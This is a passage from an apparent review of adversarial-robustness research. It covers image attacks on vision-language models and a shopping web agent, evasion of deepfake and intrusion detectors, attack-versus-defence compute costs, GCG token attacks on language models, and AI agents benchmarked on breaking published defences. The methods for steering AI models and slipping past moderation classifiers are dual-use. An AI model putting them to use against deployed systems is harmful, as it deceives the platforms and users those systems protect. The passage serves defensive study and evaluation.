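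The attacks have limits. Zhang and colleagues chose suitable images by hand, and an attentive viewer can sometimes see the perturbation. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, attempts to make a model name a chosen person almost always failed. Attacks on pictures with prominent text, such as medicine boxes, needed a budget of 32/255 because the models could still read the words. A long answer can also reveal the attack by mentioning something that is not in the picture.

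Zhang and colleagues did not test any of the three families of defence on these models. They argue that current defences are insufficient by citing earlier research on the limits of adversarial training and randomised smoothing, and on the many other defences that adaptive attacks have broken.

They add that attackers can test their images on a private account before publishing one. If a defence stops 95% of attempts and attempts succeed independently, an attacker who prepares 20 different images has a 64% chance that at least one works, and needs to publish only that one. A defence with excellent robust accuracy on a leaderboard may therefore offer little protection here.

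Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful about changes to the surrounding system. Models could describe an image before assessing it, cameras could cryptographically sign their pictures, and platforms could limit how widely a model's assessments spread.

### Purifying whole web pages

A web agent is a model that reads pages and acts on them, for example by choosing a product. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers on the inputs to an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights. The agent had to find a named product among five on a simulated shop page and, in a separate task, answer questions about text in photographs.

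The first problem was that the diffusion model works on images of 256 × 256 pixels, while the shop page measures 960 × 540. Shrinking the input to fit makes small text unreadable, and accuracy on the text questions fell by 35.7 percentage points even without an attack. Lin and colleagues instead cut the input into overlapping 256 × 256 tiles, purified each at full resolution and blended the overlaps. This reduced the loss to 4.0 points when the agent took a majority vote over 20 purified copies, and to 10.8 points when it used the average score over four, so the loss depends partly on how many copies the agent has the compute to read.

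The main purifier in the study, Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise to the parts of an image that the agent's model responds to most strongly. Lin and colleagues cut its denoising from 200 steps to four, which reduced the time to purify each copy of a shop page from 45.6 seconds to 1.05 without lowering clean accuracy.

In the shop test, the attacker altered the photograph of one wrong product to make the agent choose it. The perturbation budget of 64/255 left visible marks, but two people could still identify the products as well as in unaltered photographs. Without a defence, the agent chose the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages. The table compares purifiers with two treatments that need little computation, JPEG compression and plain random noise.

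| Defence | Points lost on clean pages | Accuracy, attacker unaware of defence | Accuracy, attacker aware of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Purifier with one fixed noise level | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer with more background noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

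The purifiers in the table beat the low-compute treatments, whose protection largely disappears once the attacker knows about them. The shop attacker cannot alter the photograph of the right product and has to make a wrong one look more convincing, which is harder than making a classifier give any wrong answer. The 57.5% at 64/255 is therefore not evidence that purifiers work better on web pages than on ImageNet, where DiffPure kept about a third of its images at 4/255.

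The more elaborate purifiers gained little from estimating the attack's location or strength. Removing Divide-and-Conquer's mask, which decides where to add the extra noise, made no clear difference. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, sample-specific noise injection, which estimates a noise level for each input, kept 56.7% accuracy, while a fixed level with the same clean accuracy kept 75.0%. The estimator barely distinguishes smooth perturbations from ordinary picture content, and its estimate for the altered photograph rose by only about 1%. In a test on only 20 pages against an attacker aware of the defence, sample-specific noise injection kept 30.0% accuracy, and DiffCAP, a purifier designed for vision-language models, kept 10.0%.

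The attacks on the purifiers used exact gradients but averaged them over only two random runs per step. Lin and colleagues ran two checks for weaknesses in the attack, both on very few pages.

The first check extended the attack from 60 steps to 180 on 20 pages and added a restart. Divide-and-Conquer's accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%, but the fixed-level purifier's fell from 95.0% to 80.0%, so 60 steps had not been enough. The starting accuracies were about 40 points higher than the results on all 60 pages, so either these 20 pages were unusually easy or the check covered only part of the attack.

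The second check tested for gradient masking on ten pages by raising the perturbation budget, which should lower accuracy. Divide-and-Conquer scored 70% at 8/255 and 16/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. The drop at 128/255 shows that the gradients helped the attacker somewhat. The lack of decline up to 24/255 is less reassuring, although each page is worth ten points, so the check could easily miss a small decline.

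Neither check covered the version with the best result, 80.8%. Its extra noise barely helped against an unaware attacker but added 23 points against an aware one. The noise may have made the purifier that much stronger, or it may only have made the gradients harder to estimate. Lin and colleagues rightly describe all the purifiers' results against an aware attacker as upper bounds.

### Detecting fake speech

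Purification can also erase the evidence for the right answer when that evidence is faint. A synthetic speech detector relies on slight traces left by the program that generated the voice, and a purifier may remove these along with the perturbation. The detector is then more likely to classify the fake as genuine.

Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, try to avoid this by purifying strongly only when an attack seems likely. Their method works on the spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time:

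1. Purify the clip lightly and measure how much the detector's score changes.
2. If the change is small, give the detector the original clip.
3. If the change is large, purify the original clip strongly and give the detector the result.

The study measures success by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector rejects genuine speech at the same rate as it accepts fakes. A lower rate is better. Three attacks raised the rate of a detector called AASIST from 1.17% to between 46.50% and 61.92%. With the new method, the rate was 2.08% to 5.00% under attack and 1.83% on unattacked clips. Purifying every clip equally gave 5.75% to 10.42% under attack and 4.11% on unattacked clips. A third detector, Res-TSSDNet, remained much weaker, with error rates of 15.68% to 21.40% under attack.

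Those attackers did not know about the purifier. Against an attacker who did, the error rate was 25.00% for AASIST and 13.33% for another detector, RawGAT-ST. This attacker had learned to keep the score change just below the limit, so the method flagged only about a third of the attacked clips instead of more than 90%. Rounding the sound values to fewer levels worked better for AASIST, with an error rate of 16.67%.

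Even these results are probably too favourable. To save computation, Kayhan and Yan used BPDA, computing gradients as if the whole purifier left its input unchanged. When Du and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10, the defence appeared about twice as robust with this shortcut as with exact gradients. The aware attack also ran for only 20 steps, on 120 fake and 120 genuine clips from one dataset. On AASIST, Kayhan and Yan's purifier had an advantage of 1.67 percentage points over uniform purification, or about two clips of each kind.

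The equal error rate understates the danger because it is calculated with a threshold chosen to suit the attacked clips, whereas a deployed detector's threshold has to be set beforehand. One attack on the undefended RawGAT-ST got 97.9% of the fakes past the original threshold, yet the equal error rate was only 20.70%. Kayhan and Yan report the defended results only as equal error rates, so the share of attacked fakes that would pass a fixed threshold could be considerably higher than those rates.

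Speed is another obstacle. On one graphics chip, the method took 8 to 15 seconds for an ordinary clip and 31 to 52 seconds for an attacked one.

### Certifying decisions about network traffic

Randomised smoothing could not realistically protect the shop page. Changing every value of one 176 × 176 product photograph by 64/255 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length about 77. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying that radius would require noise with a standard deviation about 20 times the range from black to white.

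Intrusion detection suits smoothing better. An intrusion detector examines records of network connections and flags those that look like attacks. Each record has a few dozen entries, such as packet counts and port numbers. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applied smoothing to two language models that read these records as text. The method adds noise only to entries that a remote attacker can set directly, which excludes, for example, the number of bytes the server sends back.

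With so few entries, the ℓ2 radius needed to cover an ℓ∞ change is not much larger than the change itself. Covering an ℓ∞ change of 0.05 in 14 entries requires a certified ℓ2 radius of √14 × 0.05, or 0.187. The factor of √14 is less than 4, compared with 388 for a standard ImageNet photograph. The table gives certified accuracy at the radius needed for each dataset, in units that put the entries on a common scale.

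| Dataset | Entries the attacker sets | ℓ2 radius needed | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 0.187 | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 0.250 | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 0.260 | 65.5% | 64.9% |

Without training on noisy records, the models' certified accuracy on the first two datasets was only 14% to 57%, even at a radius of 0.05. On RT-IoT2022, the standard amount of noisy training data gave a certified accuracy of about 3% at the radius in the table, and Li had to double the number of noisy copies to reach 65%.

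Li's largest reported advantage over ordinary smoothing was 72 points, with a model trained on one kind of noise and tested with another. Against a model trained for ordinary smoothing, the advantage on CIC-IDS-2018 was 4 to 19 points. On HIKARI-2021, ordinary smoothing did better with one of the two models. Using the same kind of noise in training and certification therefore seems to affect the score more than choosing the right entries, though the choice of entries still determines which attacks the certificate covers.

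The threat model is the most serious weakness. Some entries are flags that are either 0 or 1, so flipping one is a change of size 1. With 200 votes at the main noise level, the certified radius is at most 0.456, so the certificate never covers flipping a flag, which is easy for someone who writes their own packets. The certificate also assumes that all entries outside the guarantee stay fixed, but an attacker who sends more packets also changes the connection's overall rates, which Li classes as only indirectly controllable and leaves out of the guarantee.

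Li tested only about 40 records per class and trained each model with a single random seed, so differences of a few points mean little. Each certificate takes 200 passes through a language model, which Li says rules out real-time use.

### What a certificate means for security

The flag example illustrates a wider complaint by Cullen and colleagues, who argue in a 2025 position paper that certified robustness does not yet amount to security and may offer more "security theater" than protection.

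Their first concern is that people may misunderstand the word "certified". A certificate shows only that an answer is stable within a given radius of the input, but a buyer may take it to mean that the input is clean, the answer is right or the whole system is safe, and then drop other precautions. The radius is also hard to interpret. Depending on the dataset, a distance of 2 from an input may include no other genuine inputs or all of them.

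They also object that the usual threat models do not match what attackers do. Rotating or shifting a picture is easy to do and hard to notice, but it can produce a large ℓ2 change. An attacker can also make changes that are small in a different norm from the one the certificate uses. On the 960 × 540 shop page, an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers a uniform change to every pixel of only about a fifth of one brightness step.

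The third problem is the amount of computation required, and Cullen and colleagues complain that papers rarely report it in a form that helps a buyer choose. Smoothing needs many passes through the model, but these can run in parallel on many chips. Methods that calculate bounds may need only one pass, but it can take so much time and memory that they are impractical for large models. The annual verification competition compares tools under equal conditions, but it covers only methods that calculate bounds. Cullen and colleagues want comparisons across all methods, on data closer to what customers use.

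The best argument for even a narrow guarantee is that it is the only kind of robustness claim that no later attack can overturn. Better attacks lowered DiffPure's first reported robust accuracy, but no new attack can reduce the certified accuracies that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019. Those figures could be wrong only if the software had a fault or the random samples were misleading.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but they worry that calling it a guarantee will make people complacent. Stating each certificate's norm, its radius and the inputs it assumes the attacker cannot change would address much of that concern. But it would not help when the attacker can easily exceed the radius, as with the traffic flags. Certificates are most valuable where something other than the model, such as a sensor or a network protocol, keeps the attacker's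 changes small.

### Use in products

Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certification research had remained at low levels of technology readiness. They recommended shared, openly audited code, on the model of the OpenDP project for privacy software.

The evidence on commercial vision-language models is indirect, because Zhang and colleagues could see only the models' answers and could not tell which defences the developers had used. Whatever defences were in place did not stop basic attacks. Two commercial services that detect explicit images both flagged the original pictures with an average confidence above 98%, but classed the altered versions as neutral with a confidence above 90%.

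Zhang and colleagues reported their findings in February 2026 to xAI, which runs the Grok assistant on the social network X, and had received no response when they published. None of the five papers discussed here mentions a product that uses adversarial training, diffusion purification or certification, but this is weak evidence about their use because none was a survey of products.

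## How much does each defence add to the cost of an attack?

A defence can make a successful attack require a more visible perturbation, more computation, more queries or more expert work. Adversarial training mainly forces attackers to use larger perturbations. Diffusion purification mainly adds computation, but attacking one purified CIFAR-10 image took only about 18 minutes in a 2026 test. A certificate rules out successful attacks within its radius, with a small probability of error if it relies on sampling, but it doesn't make attacks outside that radius any harder.

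A defence also burdens the defender, usually on every input rather than only on the few that someone attacks. AI agents are reducing the effort that expert work takes, which threatens any defence that has survived mainly because it was tedious to attack.

### Fewer images to attack

One PGD step takes the same computation against an adversarially trained network as against an ordinary network of the same design, but the attack succeeds less often. AutoAttack fools RobustBench's top network on only about one in five of the images that the network normally gets right.

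How much this adds to an attacker's computation depends on whether they can choose the image. A spammer with thousands of pictures needs only one that works, and will find it after about five tries on average. This roughly fivefold increase in computation would hardly deter them.

An attacker who must alter one particular photograph has about a one-in-five chance of succeeding, and extra computation barely improves it, because repeated PGD runs on an image end with very similar losses. To improve the odds, the attacker has to exceed the perturbation budget and risk someone noticing. If only a machine processes the image, as may happen with a web agent, nobody is there to notice, so a larger perturbation has almost no drawback.

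### Computation against a purifier

A 100-step attack on an undefended classifier takes 100 classifier runs, each followed by a backward pass for the gradient. A purifier with 100 denoising steps puts 100 runs of a large network in front of the classifier. Because the purifier is random, the attacker also has to average over several draws at each attack step. With ten draws, the attack needs

100 attack steps × 10 draws × 100 denoising steps = 100,000 denoiser runs

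plus the backward passes. Gradient checkpointing adds another 100,000 forward runs, because it repeats each one.

Du and colleagues used 20 draws, which required 200,000 denoiser runs per image before any repeats. Their attack on DiffPure took 18 minutes per image, and a full experiment took nine days. Lee and Kim reported in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) that a similar experiment with 200 attack steps takes almost ten days on one A100, a powerful data-centre chip.

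Those figures are for testing a defence on many images. An attacker may need only one, and 18 minutes of computing time would cost 30 cents at $1 an hour.

An attacker can use less computation by calculating gradients through a shorter purifier. This surrogate attack took about four minutes per image in the comparison by Du and colleagues. The exact gradient lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy by about nine points more, but took about four and a half times as much computation. The adjoint method was the least efficient, taking 23 minutes per image and leaving accuracy at 91.67%. Du and colleagues also plotted the loss for one image, and it levelled off after about 20 of the 100 attack steps, so an attacker could perhaps stop much earlier.

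Memory used to be a bigger obstacle for attackers than time. Checkpointing removed that obstacle, and Du and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 attacks on workstation chips with 12 gigabytes of memory each. Once someone publishes a method like this, later attackers can use it without having to develop it themselves.

Li and colleagues advise against relying on extra denoising steps to make attacks require more computation again, because an attacker willing to use enough computation can still calculate the full gradient. Extra steps also multiply the defender's computation by the same factor as the attacker's. With five denoising steps, Li and colleagues' own attack required about as much computation as AutoAttack.

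Both the defender and the attacker run the denoising steps, but only the attacker has to repeat them over many draws and attack steps. With 100 attack steps and 20 draws per step, the attacker purifies an image 2,000 times, however many denoising steps each purification takes. A website that purifies a million images a day runs its purifier 500 times as often. Even if backward passes and checkpointing triple the attacker's computation, the website uses more than 100 times as much computation in a day as the attacker uses on one image.

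The computing time deters researchers from testing diffusion purifiers. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested purifiers that compress and reconstruct an image, mostly on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, but left out diffusion purifiers as "prohibitively expensive to evaluate at scale". At 18 minutes each, 50,000 images would take 625 days, and the 18-minute figure comes from CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller than ImageNet's. Räber and colleagues also point out that a defence is not robust just because its gradient is hard to compute. The long computing time may work against the defender, because a weakness can go unnoticed for longer when few people can run a thorough test.

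### What the defender pays

Adversarial training adds to the defender's computation during training, when a step that uses a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. After training, each prediction takes the same computation as one from an ordinary network of the same size.

Purification adds computing time to every input. *CLIPure* (2025) timed DiffPure at 2.22 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics chip, about 6,000 times the 0.00036 seconds taken by CLIP, the undefended classifier in that test. For ImageNet, *DRIFT* (2025) reports 5.52 seconds per image at a noise time t* of 0.05 and 17.07 seconds at 0.15, DiffPure's usual setting for that dataset. DiffPure also needed about 7 gigabytes of memory. The time grows in proportion to t*, as Nie and colleagues had found.

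Both papers' figures are believable, although both propose faster rivals to DiffPure and would benefit from making it look slow. *DRIFT* gives 11.06 seconds for DiffPure at t* = 0.1, which corresponds to 100 denoising steps, and *NADD* reports 12.3 seconds for its own purifier with the same number of steps. With ten steps, NADD took 1.2 seconds. A purifier that works with few steps saves the defender time, but it also reduces the computation an attack needs.

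Certificates from randomised smoothing can take even more computation. The table shows how many chips, running continuously, a service would need to process a million ImageNet pictures a day. The timings come from different chips, so the comparison is rough.

| Defence | Seconds per picture | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, t* = 0.15 | 17.07 | 198 |
| Smoothing with 100,000 votes (Cohen and colleagues) | 110 | 1,273 |
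| Smoothing with 10,000 votes and a single network (Lei and colleagues) | 6 | 69 |

A service could avoid most of the extra computation for certification by certifying only its most important decisions. A Lipschitz network needs none of it, because it certifies a prediction in one pass.

### Attacks just outside a certified radius

Extra effort gains an attacker nothing within the certified radius. Beyond it, the certificate guarantees nothing, and the difficulty of an attack depends on how robust the classifier is there.

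An attacker can search for adversarial examples outside the certified radius by following the gradient through noisy copies of the image. With 100 attack steps and 20 copies per step, the search uses 2,000 copies, while the defender needs 100,000 to certify a single answer. The attacker also needs backward passes, which roughly double the attacker's computation. Certifying the image therefore takes about 25 times as much computation as the attacker's search.

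On large images, the radius is also easy to exceed, because the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows changes far beyond it.

### Queries

A black-box attacker often changes the image a little, checks whether the score for the correct class falls, and keeps the change if it does. An undefended classifier gives the same image the same score every time, so each change takes one query to test. This is still true after adversarial training, but the attacker gains less from each query. In Rajhans and Khawarev's tests on decision trees, for example, retraining roughly doubled one ensemble's accuracy under an attack limited to 150 queries per input.

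A purifier makes each query less informative, because the score varies from one run to the next. Suppose the score has a random variation of 0.1 (its standard deviation) and a useful change lowers it by 0.01. The attacker averages n queries before the change and n after it. For the drop to be twice as large as the random error in the difference between the averages, n has to satisfy

2 × 0.1 × √(2/n) = 0.01

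which gives n = 800. A search that tries 1,000 changes would then take about 800,000 queries instead of 1,000. At 2.22 seconds each, they would occupy one of the defender's chips for about 20 days. The defender should be able to notice this and limit the account.

Real attackers would probably accept more mistakes and use fewer queries. They also benefit if the defender averages many runs to make the service more accurate, because this does most of their averaging for them. With 100 runs per query, the random variation falls to 0.01 and n falls from 800 to 8. Returning only the final label would reveal less, though an attacker can still learn something from when the label changes.

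Attackers can also avoid most queries to the defended system by building the image on other models. Zhang and colleagues fooled commercial models with perturbations computed on public ones, and an attacker who suspects that a system uses a purifier can download one and include it in the attack. An image that works on 30% of the purifier's random draws needs 3.3 submissions on average to get through. Query limits therefore help most when the attacker has no good substitute for the defended system.

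### When both sides buy more computation

Attackers and defenders can both use more compute, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each gains from doing so. The paper studies language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. Its main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text. GCG uses gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens, keeps the best one, and repeats.

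GCG's success rate rose smoothly with computation against both ordinary and adversarially trained models, whereas PGD on images soon stops improving. A likely reason is that GCG changes one token at a time, so it takes much longer to run out of changes to try.

Adversarial training also worked quickly. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and clean texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most work on images.

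Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender uses more computation for training. When they plotted the attacker's computation against the defender's on logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so doubling the defender's computation less than doubles what the attacker needs. The attacker therefore gains if both sides keep doubling their computation on a given model. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the defender would have to use 100 times as much computation to make an attack require ten times as much.

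But the slope doesn't show which side uses more computation to begin with. On the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% of a model's pretraining computation on each message succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining computation reduced this to less than 10%. The training therefore used only as much computation as attacking ten messages. A provider who faces thousands of attacks could find this worthwhile even with an unfavourable slope.

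Larger models may eventually favour the defender. As models grew, reaching a given level of robustness took more computation, but the computation needed to attack them rose faster. Howe and colleagues expect that, if the trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more computation than defending it. They are extrapolating from classifiers and a single training method, so their prediction is a reason for some optimism but too uncertain to plan around.

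The protection also depended on where the attacker put the extra tokens. Training against tokens at the end of a text helped large models against tokens inserted 90% of the way through, but it did not reliably help any model against tokens at the beginning. An attacker who can move the tokens may therefore avoid much of the added effort, just as an attacker on images can by switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 perturbations.

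### Expert work and AI agents

Breaking a new defence used to require someone who could read its code, work out why standard attacks failed and write a better one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do this work. It contains 51 implementations of image defences from research papers and 24 from a self-study course, which rewrote published defences to make them easy to analyse. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images and has to return altered images within a fixed budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy.

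| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

In a March 2025 version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues recorded where the agents got stuck. The best agent on real defences at that time used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defences to run correctly, obtained gradients for 22, found a useful attack direction for 13 and broke 11. Half of its 40 failures came before it began to compute a gradient.

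Many of these failures had little to do with robustness. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not contain. People struggle with such code too. Carlini and colleagues started with 211 suitable papers and could reproduce the defences from only 46. Old or messy code can delay an attacker, but it gives no protection once someone gets it running.

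Other failures did involve the defences. When a defence masked its gradients, the agents could follow the gradients but never worked out how to repair them. In one case, an agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient that was useless for the attack.

The agents' language model fees ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, excluding GPU costs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cheapest, broke six of the 51 real defences, at a little over $4 in fees per success, including the failed attempts.

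The 37% figure does not mean that the other 63% are safe. The benchmark defines a break so strictly that some genuine defences can never count as broken. For example, the network from Mądry's group keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack. The agents also used models from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer models are much better at this kind of work. *Claudini* (2026) reports that newer agents wrote attacks on language models that beat more than 30 published methods, mostly by combining and tuning existing ideas.

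Automated search can threaten many defences even with only known tools, since Tramèr and colleagues needed nothing more for their attacks. *Claudini* argues that this kind of search should become the minimum test for a new defence. That seems reasonable, because an attempt can cost a few dollars and designers can run the search themselves before they publish.

Readily available expertise helps attackers most against defences that hide their gradients or have a complicated pipeline. It helps less against adversarial training, since AutoAttack already automates most of the attack, and expertise cannot overturn a correct certificate. The benefit against purification is in between, because an agent can repair a faulty gradient, as Kassis and colleagues did for MimicDiffusion, but still needs the compute to run the denoiser.

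The table compares what each family adds to the attacker's costs with what it costs the defender.

| Cost | Adversarial training | Diffusion purification | Randomised smoothing | Proofs from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation needed | Above 8/255 for most CIFAR-10 images with the best network | Often larger, but smooth changes can get through | Above the certified radius, apart from sampling error | Above the certified radius |
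| Computation to attack one image | Unchanged per step | 100,000 denoiser runs or more with 100 denoising steps; 18 minutes in one test | About 20 noisy copies per step outside the radius | Unchanged per step outside the radius |
| Black-box queries | One per change tested, with fewer successes | Many more if each answer uses fresh noise and a single run | Few extra, because the vote steadies the answer | One per change tested outside the radius |
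| Expert work | Little, since standard attacks work | Some, though methods for exact gradients are now public | Some outside the radius, to average over the noise | Little outside the radius |
| Defender's computation | About nine times as much per training step; none extra per input | Usually seconds per input | Thousands of network runs per certified answer | Special training, then one pass for a Lipschitz network or up to many minutes for a verifier |
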